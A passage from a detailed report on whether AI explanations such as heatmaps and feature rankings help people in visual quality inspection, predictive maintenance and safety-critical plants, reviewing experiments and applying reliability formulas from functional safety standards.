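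By the same calculation, if error rates stayed the same, workers with only the score would catch 41 of the 50 defective boards and reject about 480 good ones. Workers with the heatmap would catch 46 or 47 and reject only about 40 good ones. On a real line, the heatmap's main benefit would then be that workers reject hundreds fewer good boards. But their error rates would probably change, because people learn what to expect from what they see.

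Senoner and colleagues acknowledge the unusual share of defects and argue that it probably mattered little, because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how large the difference would be on a line where defects are rare. They used so many defective boards because, at a defect rate of 0.5%, a worker would have to inspect 5,600 boards to see 28 defective ones, which would take almost 16 hours at ten seconds each.

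If the factory sent only the flagged boards to an inspector, the share of defective boards would be roughly the same as in the experiment. But the inspector would have to overrule the model on nearly four boards in five, while the workers in Zug had to do so on only five of 200. And nobody would inspect the three or four defective boards that the model had passed.

### The chocolate-factory experiments

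Researchers cannot control which mistakes a real model makes, and five mistakes are too few to compare one kind with another. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, solved this problem by running their study without a model. They wrote the verdicts and placed the highlights themselves, so they could set how often each was wrong.

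Participants looked at pictures of a mould with 81 chocolate bars in three rows. In a faulty mould, one bar had a tiny defect, such as an air bubble, a hair or a fracture. Before each picture, the screen showed the supposed AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay", for a second and a half. The participant then had five seconds to decide. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

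In the first experiment, thirty people from a university's volunteer pool judged 90 moulds with the boxes and 90 without. In the second, another thirty people judged 150 with the boxes and 150 without. The researchers made the second experiment harder by using only fractures, the defect people had most often overlooked, and by giving every bar the same lighting. In both experiments, two thirds of the moulds were faulty. The system was right 70% of the time, and its errors were split equally among missed faults, false alarms and misplaced boxes. When a box was misplaced, the system had correctly judged the mould faulty but marked an intact bar instead of the fault.

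These are the percentages of wrong decisions:

| Situation | First experiment, verdict only | First experiment, verdict and box | Second experiment, verdict only | Second experiment, verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, box in the right place | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Fault missed by the system, no box | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
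| No fault, box on an intact bar | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| No fault, no box | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. A correctly placed box almost eliminated mistakes in the harder experiment, and a misplaced one nearly doubled them.

False alarms did little harm. Participants looked at the box, saw an intact bar and passed the mould faster than they did without a box (3.1 seconds instead of 4.1 in the second experiment). The same may have happened with the three good boards that the model in Zug flagged. When the system missed a fault, it showed no box, and error rates were somewhat higher in the half of the experiment with boxes than in the half without. Participants perhaps took the absence of a box as reassurance, but the difference could be due to chance.

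The misplaced boxes are the most interesting case because the system's verdict was right. Participants had just read that the chocolate was faulty, yet in the second experiment they passed more than half of these moulds. They relied on the explanation, found that it was wrong and rejected the correct verdict as well. This is not overreliance in the usual sense, since they went against the prediction.

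### What participants looked at

A person can overlook a fault or see it and dismiss it. Müller and colleagues recorded eye movements to distinguish the two. In the second experiment, participants spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould when a box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of cases with a misplaced box and 74.9% without a box. In the first experiment, the figures were 75.5% and 85.8%.

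These drops are close to the increases in mistakes. In the first experiment, both are about ten percentage points. In the second, looks at the fault fell by 21 points and mistakes rose by 25. Most of the additional mistakes therefore probably happened because people never looked at the fault, though averages can't prove this for individual decisions. A few people hardly searched beyond the box, a few searched at length, and most were in between.

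Stopping the search when the box contained no fault was a poor strategy in these experiments. False alarms and misplaced boxes were equally common, so an intact bar inside the box meant a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere. On a line with 0.5% defective parts, an empty box would nearly always be a false alarm, so an inspector who moved on would nearly always be right. This makes the habit easy to pick up, and it is hard to notice because nobody learns of the occasional fault missed outside the box.

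Müller and colleagues point out that psychologists have observed this effect, known as attentional tunnelling, for about thirty years. Readers of mammograms who saw a mark on healthy tissue sometimes concluded that a patient with cancer had none. People searching luggage or military terrain found marked targets more often and unmarked ones less often. Marks that help more also tend to do more harm when they are wrong. In one study of tumours on medical images, people were better at finding targets inside a solid circle than inside a dashed one, but worse at finding targets outside it. The two chocolate experiments fit this pattern, as both the benefit and the harm were larger in the harder one.

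### How often a highlight may be wrong

Across all moulds, participants made fewer mistakes with the boxes than without them: on 8.7% of moulds versus 14.3% in the first experiment, and 12.5% versus 24.3% in the second. This benefit depends on the mixture of cases, since correctly placed boxes were almost five times as common as misplaced ones. If each of the five situations counts equally, the error rates in the second experiment are nearly the same, at 23.2% with boxes and 23.5% without.

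The results allow a rough estimate of the break-even point for faulty moulds with a box. In the second experiment a correct box saved 30.8 mistakes per hundred moulds and a misplaced one added 24.8. If p is the share of misplaced boxes, the two effects cancel when:

30.8 × (1 − p) = 24.8 × p

This gives a p of about 0.55. On this estimate, more than half of the boxes could be in the wrong place before they did more harm than good. A plant should not rely heavily on this figure, because it assumes that people treat boxes the same way however often they are wrong, whereas earlier research found that people rely more on marks that are usually right. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If a heatmap is always misplaced for one type of defect, the average may look excellent while that defect reaches customers.

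How often real heatmaps are misplaced depends on the method. PatchCore can correctly reject a part while putting the peak in the wrong place only by coincidence, such as when a board with a cracked joint also has a speck of dust on it. This can happen much more easily when a classifier's map is generated separately from its verdict. The accurate wafer classifiers, for example, had Grad-CAM maps that showed the same corner blob for every class. An inspector using them would often get a correct verdict with a mark in the wrong place, which is the combination that caused the harm in the chocolate experiments.

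The boxes in these experiments did not explain a model's output, because there was no model. They still reduced mistakes from 32.7% to 1.9% when they marked the fault. Inspectors benefit from being shown the right location, whatever its source, so better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to a model.

The size of these effects may be different in a real plant. The participants were not inspectors and had no stake in the quality of the chocolate. They had five seconds, faults were very common, and the system was wrong far more often than a plant would tolerate. Heatmaps might also make people search more widely than bounding boxes do, because they fade out instead of ending at a sharp edge and may colour several places at once. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy, because it appeared in both experiments and agrees with the older research.

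### Decisions without a clear right answer

Many inspection decisions are matters of degree, unlike whether a board in Zug worked or a chocolate bar was broken. Two experienced inspectors may disagree about whether a scratch on a casing is acceptable or a biscuit is too dark to sell, without either being wrong.

In a later study, *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller examined whether highlights can shift the standard people apply to such cases. Every chocolate bar pictured had a fault. Participants decided whether to keep or discard each one and rated how serious the fault was.

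The measures used in the other experiments would not detect this kind of influence. If a red patch makes a faint scratch look worse and the inspector discards the part, no defect label shows that the decision was wrong, so defect detection rate and balanced accuracy cannot capture the change. The plant would only see that it discards more parts. Min–max scaling the colours could make this worse, because it puts a red spot on every part. A plant can check for a shift by giving the same borderline parts to inspectors with and without the heatmap and comparing how many they discard. If the numbers differ, it would still have to decide which standard it wants.

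### When heatmaps help in other studies

A handful of experiments cannot show how typical their results are. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies in which people worked with heatmaps from real image models. The review is independent of the evidence above because its search took place in February 2024, before the Siemens results appeared, and the chocolate experiments did not qualify, since their AI was simulated.

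Forty-seven of the 68 studies compared heatmaps with no heatmaps. Of these, 55% found that heatmaps helped in at least some conditions, 30% found that they worsened performance and 70% found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because a single study can have more than one result, such as a benefit on easy images and none on difficult ones. Every study also counts equally, even a small one that found no effect but had little chance of detecting one. Only about half of all 68 studies reported statistical analyses of how well people performed.

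The review distinguishes tasks about the image from tasks about the model. An inspector looking for a crack has a task about the image, while a developer checking whether the model relies on the background has a task about the model. Müller found that heatmaps helped less often in tasks about the image, and usually only when the model's prediction was correct. In tasks about the model, they usually helped only when the prediction was wrong.

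This makes sense if an inspector uses the heatmap mainly to decide where to look. The heatmap tends to highlight what the inspector is looking for when the prediction is correct, but has nothing useful to highlight when the prediction is wrong. A developer, by contrast, learns most from a heatmap that highlights something clearly irrelevant. The results from the chocolate experiments and the radiologists fit this pattern. The workers in Zug are an exception, as the heatmap also helped them overrule wrong predictions. Reference images or the small number of boards may explain the difference.

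The choice of explanation method had little effect on how well people performed. Automated measures of heatmap quality, including fidelity to the model, also predicted people's performance poorly. A plant that picks the heatmap with the best deletion score learns something about the model but should not expect its inspectors to catch more defects. People's own opinions are no better a guide, since heatmaps often increased their trust in the AI without improving their performance with it.

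Two earlier reviews of explanations of all kinds were rather pessimistic. As Müller reports, Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but no better than with an unexplained one. Fok and Weld suggested that explanations help only when they let people verify the prediction. Each review included just two or three studies of image classification, so they provide little evidence about inspection. Fok and Weld's idea does, however, fit the different results for circuit boards and X-rays.

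Most participants in the collection of 68 studies were laypeople, and only six studies tested experts in the subject of the images. Over two thirds of the studies used everyday pictures that anyone can classify. Among the specialised image sets, six were medical, one came from sonar and one showed chess positions. None came from a production line. Conclusions about factories therefore rely heavily on the Siemens experiment, which covered one site, one type of product and one model.

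### Running a trial at one's own station

A plant that wants to know whether a heatmap helps its own inspectors has to test it on them. If the true benefit were half of what Senoner and colleagues found, a trial with the same design would need about 120 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more inspectors than most factories have.

In the chocolate experiments, everybody worked both with and without the boxes. Comparing each person's results across the two conditions requires fewer participants, and thirty were enough to reveal large effects in both directions. Half of them started with the boxes and half without, which prevents practice or tiredness from favouring one condition. In a factory, the two conditions need different boards of similar difficulty, since an inspector may remember a board with an unusual defect.

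Finding enough of the model's mistakes is harder. The second chocolate experiment included 15 defects that the model had missed. The model from Zug misses about one defective board in fourteen, so a plant using it would need about 210 defective boards to get 15 misses. At a defect rate of 0.5%, that takes 42,000 boards. The plant would probably have to draw on returned products and archived images. It should separately select cases where the verdict was correct but the heatmap was misplaced, since these are easy to overlook if the plant records only whether the verdict was right.

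The trial should also record how the model performs alone and how inspectors perform without it. In Zug, comparison with the model alone showed that workers who saw only a score made the model's results worse. The Zug experiment did not measure how workers performed without the model, which a plant needs to know to decide whether to install the system at all.

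## What is known about maintenance engineers and model developers

Researchers can score an inspector's decision about a circuit board immediately because they already know whether the board works. When an alarm flags a bearing, nobody knows that day whether the alarm was correct. If the engineer leaves the bearing running, it may take weeks to find out, and if the engineer replaces it, researchers may never know.

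Suppose a plant gets 100 alarms, repairs 60 of the machines and leaves 40 running, and 8 of those 40 fail. More than a fifth of the 60 repaired machines would probably have failed too, because the engineers presumably repaired the ones that looked worst, but nobody knows how many more. An explanation that persuaded engineers to repair every machine with an alarm would reduce failures, even if most of the extra repairs were unnecessary.

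The engineer must also decide when to act. Suppose a repair costs €5,000 today because production has to stop, €1,000 at the weekend, and €50,000 if the machine breaks down first. Waiting is cheaper on average if the probability of a breakdown before the weekend is below about 8%. An explanation that ranks vibration as the most important input doesn't provide that probability. Pashami and colleagues argue that the value of a maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alarms than on whether operators take relevant action.

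The time available for this decision also depends on the person's job. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) write that, in their experience from projects at the automation company ABB, maintenance engineers plan far ahead and can judge a model's output, while plant operators often have to react quickly and rely on what they know of their own plant. They present their conclusions as theses that still need testing. Cummins and colleagues found that maintenance explanations are generally not designed for any particular audience.

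### An experiment with a maintenance aid

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested explanations on 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in process operations. The students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was normal, slightly faulty or failing, and a decision aid gave an estimate for every case. Each student worked through 12 cases with each of four displays: no explanation, a weight for each of five sensor features, if-then rules, or both weights and rules.

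The aid was wrong in eight of the 48 cases, and the researchers chose the errors. In four of these cases, it used a feature that was not among the five that a fictional company prescribed. In the other four, it gave the wrong weight to a reading that the company considered unreliable near a threshold. The explanations therefore contained the information needed to spot the errors.

No display had a significant effect on how often students judged the component correctly, used correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Trust, confidence, workload and response time did not change significantly either.

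Each of the 24 students saw only two wrong estimates with each display, for a total of 48 per display. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with feature weights as without an explanation, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.6 to 3.4. The result is compatible with both a large benefit and moderate harm, so it does not show that explanations have no effect.

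The experiment also left out most of what makes maintenance difficult. An answer was correct if it followed the company's procedure, and nobody had to decide when to repair anything. The students had learned to work out the answer from graphs and thresholds, so an explanation could save them only part of the work.

The same University of Toronto research group's project page, *Human-AI Interaction*, lists a later experiment on reliability maintenance by Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023). According to the page, researchers have not agreed on which explanations, if any, help the people who use these systems.

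### Trust and use in industry

Much of the other evidence concerns whether people would accept a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a nuclear power company on an application that shows predictions and explanations for cooling-water pumps. The researchers surveyed people at a nuclear engineering conference. Respondents would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation if the application gave them enough information to trust it, even without understanding the algorithm.

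This finding concerns people's willingness to follow a recommendation, and they can be just as willing to follow a wrong one. Walker and colleagues propose a study of whether such models improve decisions. Its two interfaces differ in whether they show the model's recommendation, so it would test the effect of the model more than that of the explanation.

Trust still matters because a system can't prevent failures if nobody uses it. Kotriwala and colleagues mention operators who lose confidence in automatic process control and switch it off. But a plant needs to measure trust, satisfaction and correct action separately, because an engineer can trust a system and like its screens but still replace a healthy pump.

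The EXPLAIN project studied AI explanations in working companies from May 2022 to May 2025. It covered eight industrial use cases, according to *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by ITEA, the European research programme behind the project. The teams first observed and interviewed staff at work, then built prototypes and evaluated them with interviews, surveys and real-world testing.

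Four prototypes reached at least technology readiness level 6, meaning roughly that they had worked in a realistic environment. They covered anomaly detection, vibration monitoring, visual inspection and support for operators of froth flotation, a process that uses bubbles to separate minerals from ore. Viking Analytics now sells the vibration tool, which helps users decide which machines need attention first. The electronics company Prodrive uses the inspection tool internally so that staff without AI expertise can set up inspections.

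ITEA reports that the inspection tool saves considerable time and money but gives no figures. The summary also omits how often users made correct decisions, how many failures they prevented and how many repairs were unnecessary. The project is good evidence that companies can build explanations into tools their staff will use, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations rather than from the models, the better screens or the staff's involvement in the design.

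### A field trial

A brief search found no field trial that compared the number of failures or unnecessary repairs with and without explanations, though one may exist. Such a trial could give all maintenance crews the same model and alarms, but show explanations only to randomly chosen crews. Randomising explanations by alarm instead of by crew would be simpler, but engineers might apply what they learned from one explanation to later alarms that came without one.

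A technician who does not know which crew did the work could recover some of the evidence that repairs remove by examining every replaced part and measuring its wear. This would show whether the part was damaged, though not exactly how long it would have lasted. The plant could also leave a random sample of machines with backups running after an alarm and watch them closely, but it should not do this where a failure could injure someone.

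The trial would need about 700 repairs in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of unnecessary repairs from 40% to 30%. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar. Missed failures are rarer, so counting enough of them would take even longer. The plant should also record the warning time and the cost of downtime, since an explanation might improve the timing of repairs without changing their number.

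### Related evidence from loan decisions

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation that maintenance systems also use. It studied them in predictive process monitoring, which forecasts how a business process will end. The task was to accept or reject loan applications, so it involved no machines, wear or choice of when to act.

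The 179 participants, mostly students and people recruited online, each judged four applications before and after seeing an explanation. The model's predictions were right for two of the applications and wrong for the other two. The researchers told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, but it was the same model and its actual accuracy was 85%. The explanation was a list of important features, an if-then rule or a counterfactual.

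These are averages per participant, out of four:

| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Predictions followed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Feature importance | 2.14 | 2.21 | 2.90 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.30 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 | 3.41 |
| 63% | Feature importance | 2.13 | 2.45 | 3.16 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.23 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 | 3.48 |

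Only counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, by 0.31 on average, and most of the gain came from participants who believed the model was 63% accurate. Yet participants were least satisfied with counterfactuals and most satisfied with rules, which had no significant effect on their decisions. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' confidence.

At least one of the two averages in the last row of the table must be wrong. If participants followed 3.48 of the four predictions on average, they followed at least 1.48 of the two wrong ones, so they could be right at most 2.52 times on average. The published average is 2.84. This group has the largest gain, so the main result needs checking.

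Chae and colleagues also report that participants who believed the model was 96% accurate made worse decisions, by 0.26 on average, even before they saw the explanations. Nearly all of this difference comes from the group that averaged 1.70. The other two groups did about as well as participants who had been told it was 63% accurate, so the evidence that a high stated accuracy makes people careless is weak.

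*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), another loan experiment, supports the finding about counterfactuals. Its 288 participants each judged eight applications. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand, while feature-based explanations did no better than the other conditions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that an AI prediction tended to improve decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved them further.

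A counterfactual explanation such as "the alarm would clear if vibration were normal" at least gives a maintenance engineer a specific claim to consider. But unlike a loan application, a bearing responds to physical causes, so a plant would need to test counterfactual explanations on its own alarms.

### The cost of checking

The main account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the model's answer easier than solving the problem alone. This condition comes from Fok and Weld's view that explanations must allow verification. If checking takes as long as a full diagnosis, an engineer has little reason to do it and will either trust the alarm or ignore the explanation.

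The check also has to catch errors. If it never rejects a correct alarm, its expected cost is:

cost = c + (1 − d) × p × L

Here c is the time the check takes, d is the share of false alarms it catches, p is the probability that an alarm is false, and L is the time lost by acting on a false one. Suppose one alarm in ten is false and acting on it wastes ten hours. Engineers who follow every alarm without checking then lose an average of one hour per alarm. With a full diagnosis that takes 40 minutes and catches every false alarm, the average loss, including the time spent checking, is 40 minutes. With a five-minute check that catches 80% of false alarms, it is 17 minutes, but if the check catches only 5%, it is 62 minutes, which is worse than not checking.

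If the explanation for a vibration alarm reads "vibration: 0.30", the engineer knows which sensor contributed to the alarm but still has to do the whole diagnosis. The screen could instead attribute the alarm to a narrow frequency band and show beside it the raw spectrum, a graph of how strongly the machine vibrates at each frequency.

Damage to the outer ring of a bearing produces a pulse each time a ball rolls over it. If the outer ring is fixed and the balls press straight outwards, the frequency is:

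f = (n / 2) × s × (1 − b / D)

In this formula, n is the number of balls, s is the number of shaft rotations per second, b is the diameter of a ball and D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. For nine balls of 8 mm on a 40 mm circle and a shaft turning 25 times a second, f is 90 pulses a second, or 90 Hz. If the model attributes the alarm to the band around 90 Hz, the engineer can look for peaks at 90, 180 and 270 Hz and compare them with a spectrum recorded when the machine was healthy. A single large peak at 25 Hz would point to an unbalanced rotor instead. This check takes a trained engineer perhaps a few minutes.

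The display would make only some errors easy to catch. If the shaft slows to 20 rotations a second, the expected frequency falls to 72 Hz, so the screen must use the actual speed. The highlighted band could also draw attention away from a second fault at another frequency, as misplaced boxes did in the chocolate experiments. Even a clear peak at 90 Hz doesn't show whether the bearing will last until the weekend. An estimate of remaining useful life (RUL) is harder to check this way because no machine reading shows it.

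None of the experiments above tested such a display. Kotriwala and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure how long people need to understand an explanation. Kotriwala's group knew of only one publication that had done so. A plant could measure it easily by timing engineers on old alarms, including false ones, whose causes are known.

### Overreliance and its remedies

Participants in the experiment by Chae and colleagues followed about three of the four predictions, although only two were right. One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* with 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out.

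Participants' first answers were correct 65.5% of the time. After seeing the model's suggestion, usually with an explanation, they were correct 72.3% of the time, about as often as the model itself (73%). When the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong, so they distinguished good advice from bad to some extent.

More persuasive explanations were not always more useful. Participants without AI experience who received written explanations changed their answer 76.7% of the time when the model was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues did this analysis after their original study did not go as planned, so its results are better treated as leads than as firm findings.

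Everyone in this analysis recorded an answer first, so the analysis cannot show how much that step helped. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues that compared such procedures with ordinary explanations. Designs that made people think first reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. Recording an answer first might also make people reject correct advice, since participants in the dropout study who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it.

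For a maintenance alarm, the screen could show the raw trends first and reveal the model's fault class only after the engineer has entered a diagnosis. The engineer would still know from the alarm that the model had found something. The extra minutes are worthwhile before an expensive repair but not when a machine must stop immediately.

Showing the model's confidence is quicker, but Cau and Spano found that people relied on the model more when its confidence was high. This helps only if the confidence is accurate, meaning, for example, that about 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence are correct.

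Plant managers may also worry that engineers will lose their own skills. In an experiment with 628 people, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations with contrastive ones, which addressed the difference between the model's choice and the choice a person would probably make. The contrastive explanations improved the decisions people later made without the model and did not reduce their accuracy with it. For the bearing, such an explanation might read: "You may suspect an unbalanced rotor, but the peak is at 90 Hz, not 25 Hz." The comparison will be irrelevant if the system does not correctly predict the engineer's mistake.

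### False cues in the training images

A developer uses a heatmap to examine the model rather than the part. Suppose a factory photographs good castings on the production line but defective ones in the quality laboratory, where a blue clamp holds them. A classifier can learn to recognise the clamp instead of the defects. It will then do very well on test images from the same two places but fail when a defective casting appears on the line without the clamp.

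If the heatmaps for "defective" repeatedly mark the clamp, the developer has a good reason to investigate. The next step is to photograph a good casting in the clamp. If the score for "defective" rises sharply, the model relies on the clamp or on something else in the laboratory, and repeating the test with the clamp on the production line would show which. The same approach works for a paper label that staff attach to rejected parts.

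A model's reliance on lighting is harder to detect. A brighter lamp in the laboratory changes the whole image, so there is no single region for the heatmap to highlight. The heatmap may highlight the casting itself and look plausible. The developer would have to photograph the same castings under both lamps to find the problem.

This check works well for a cue the developer already suspects, but discovering one that nobody has mentioned is harder. Müller's review found that heatmaps usually helped people with tasks about the model only when the model's prediction was wrong. A model that relies on the clamp gets most of the available test images right, so developers would mostly be looking at heatmaps where they are less likely to help.

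Two of the experiments above offer indirect evidence, though neither tested developers with heatmaps. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, and 87% of participants missed it. The model had agreed with their answer in all these cases, so they had little reason to read closely. In the maintenance experiment, students knew which features the aid was supposed to use, yet seeing its feature weights did not significantly help them reject wrong estimates.

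In a direct test, researchers would train some models on images with a planted cue, such as a small label on every defective part, and others on images without it. Developers would examine the models without knowing what might be wrong, and only half of the developers would have heatmaps. The researchers would count both the planted cues found and the false reports. The models without a planted cue are necessary because a developer who suspects every patch of colour outside the part would find all the cues but waste a lot of time.

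### Retraining the model

In *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection*, Clement, Nguyen and colleagues used heatmaps to improve a model that outlines power cables and towers in photographs. The model often failed to outline cables correctly when the background contained similar objects. An expert studied heatmaps of the training images and suggested widening the labelled area around thin cables and adding labels for confusing objects, such as white road markings.

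After retraining, the overlap between predicted and true areas (IoU) on the original test set rose modestly for cables, the category that most needed improvement, from 55.06% to 58.11%. Scores for the three types of tower hardly changed, so the average over all four categories rose only from 83.94% to 84.72%. The study did not compare these gains with those from relabelling by an expert who had seen only the model's mistakes. Such an expert might well have noticed the road markings without a heatmap.

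Clement and colleagues corrected the labels, not the heatmaps. Another approach they describe adds a penalty based on explanations to the training objective. A developer could mark the clamp as irrelevant and train the model to minimise:

loss = classification error + λ × heat on the clamp

λ sets how strongly training discourages heat in the marked area. Dong and colleagues' training method is not a test of this remedy, because nobody corrects the heatmaps it uses as targets.

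The penalty can easily mislead the developer, because training directly reduces the heat that would otherwise serve as a warning. If the heatmap method is not faithful, the model may learn to keep the clamp blue on the heatmap while still relying on the clamp. The developer can instead remove the false cue from the data by photographing good and defective castings in the same clamp. With either method, the retrained model has to pass the original check, in which its score for a good casting should stay the same with and without the clamp.

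## What explanations contribute to safety in a hazardous plant

A model that only adds a warning leaves a plant's existing protection in place. If the plant uses the model to postpone an inspection or skip a test, a fault the model misses can stay hidden until it injures somebody.

Suppose a compressor feeds gas into a pressure vessel, and a shutdown valve must close to cut off the gas if the pressure gets too high. The valve stays open in normal operation, so nobody would notice if it stuck. Technicians therefore close it once a year as a test. The plant installs a model that checks the valve's position and air-supply readings for signs of sticking. Each alarm comes with a ranking of the sensors.

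If the plant keeps the annual test, the next test will find a stuck valve that the model misses, just as it would have without the model. Most of the model's misses therefore leave the plant no worse off than before. The model can still do some harm if false alarms lead to needless work on pressurised equipment, or if technicians take the test less seriously because they rely on the model.

Now suppose the plant tests the valve only every four years unless the model raises an alarm. If the model raises no alarm, a valve that sticks soon after a test can stay stuck for almost four years instead of one. The model and its explanations have not changed, but people's safety now depends on how often the model misses a fault.

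### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working when needed. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electrical and programmable equipment of this kind. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) outlines how companies apply it. Engineers identify the situations that could injure or kill people and assess how serious each risk is. For the serious risks, they use prescribed methods to avoid design errors and calculate how likely the components are to fail at random. An independent body then checks whether they have met the requirements.

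The compressor's safety function cuts off the gas when the pressure reaches its limit. It needs a pressure sensor, a controller and the valve, and it fails if any of them fails. Suppose the pressure reaches the limit once every ten years, and the company accepts at most one failed shutdown every 2,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005.

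IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of failure on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

For functions needed more often, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. The compressor's shutdown has to meet SIL 2.

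For a single valve, engineers can estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as:

PFD ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate at which hidden faults occur and T is the time between tests. The division by 2 reflects that a fault occurs, on average, halfway between two tests. If a valve sticks once in 100 years, an annual test gives a probability of 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. Testing every four years gives 0.02, which meets only SIL 1. (This leaves out the sensor and the controller.)

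The model can make up for the longer interval if it catches enough stuck valves. If it promptly catches a share d of them and technicians repair those at once, the estimate becomes:

PFD ≈ (1 − d)λT / 2

With a test every four years, d has to be 75% to bring the probability back to 0.005. The argument for the longer interval therefore depends on the share of stuck valves the model catches. The quality of its explanations doesn't appear in the formula. The annual test may also have exposed hidden faults in the sensor and the controller, which a model of the valve would not find.

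IEC 61508 requires more than a failure probability in the right band. A trained model usually makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same readings, unlike a valve, which fails at random as it wears. The standard treats such repeatable mistakes as systematic errors and deals with them mainly through how engineers specify, develop and test the software.

### Independent layers of protection

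Plants use several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause an accident. If the shutdown fails in one of 200 cases and a spring-loaded relief valve fails independently in one of 100, both fail in one of 20,000. If dirt in the gas blocked both valves in one case in 1,000, they would fail together at least 20 times as often.

An explanation comes from the same model and the same readings as the prediction, so it isn't an independent layer of protection. Suppose the pressure sensor sticks at its normal reading of 9 bar while the real pressure climbs. A model that relies on this sensor predicts a low risk. SHAP gives pressure an attribution of 0 because the reading equals the reference. The explanation is faithful to the model, but it makes the wrong prediction look better supported.

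Having an operator review each explanation does not solve this, because when the model misses a fault, the explanation may contain nothing suspicious. Suppose the model misses one fault in ten and the operator normally catches nine out of ten of its errors. If the operator caught missed faults at that rate, one fault in 100 would get through. If the operator caught only one in ten of them, nine faults in 100 would get through.

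If a pressure sensor fails, an operator who walks to the vessel and reads a separate mechanical gauge adds protection, because the gauge works without that sensor. A predictive model that uses the same pressure sensor as the shutdown system can't count as a separate layer of protection.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

To support a claim about missed faults, the plant has to test the model on real faults. If the model misses a share m of all faults, the probability that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The plant can rule out a miss rate of m or more with 95% confidence once this probability falls to 0.05 or below:

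| Claimed upper limit on the miss rate | Faults needed if the model misses none | Faults needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The model in the Siemens experiment missed two of 28 defective boards, or about 7%. By the same reasoning, its true miss rate could be as high as about 21%. A model that had caught all three failures in the Metro do Porto data could still miss up to 63% of such failures.

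The compressor plant needs a detection rate of only 75%, so detecting 11 stuck valves with no misses would be enough. But if each valve sticks once in 100 years, 11 cases would take about 22 years to occur at a site with 50 such valves, and 299 would take almost 600 years.

The faults also have to be independent and similar to those the model will have to detect. Ten recordings of the same stuck valve count as one case. Engineers can collect cases faster by jamming valves on a test rig, but the result may not apply to valves that corrode slowly. They should set the alarm threshold before the test, because a threshold chosen afterwards could make almost any model look good. If they retrain the model, they can't assume the old result applies to the new version.

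Heatmaps and sensor rankings do not provide these trials. Convincing explanations for healthy valves, however many there are, do not increase the number of stuck valves tested. Good deletion scores, formal proofs and conformal prediction intervals do not increase it either.

### Uses in a safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a plant is acceptably safe. Explanations can contribute to it in at least four ways, though each also needs other evidence.

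Explanations can reveal hazards during development. Suppose the attributions show that the valve model relies heavily on the number of days since the last test. This input was probably useful in the old data, because technicians free any sticking valve when they test it. But the number never exceeded 365 in that data, and under the new schedule it rises to 1,460. An engineer who sees the attributions has good reason to investigate this reliance before the plant changes its schedule, for example by retraining the model without the input and repeating the tests.

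Explanations can also show that a model relies on a sensor that has failed. If the valve's position sensor goes dead and reads 0, the sensor may move to the top of the ranking. An automatic check for impossible or frozen readings detects the failure more reliably, since it doesn't depend on somebody reading the list. The ranking is more useful for finding which predictions the dead sensor affected. Engineers can confirm the effect by replacing the sensor's readings and running the model again.

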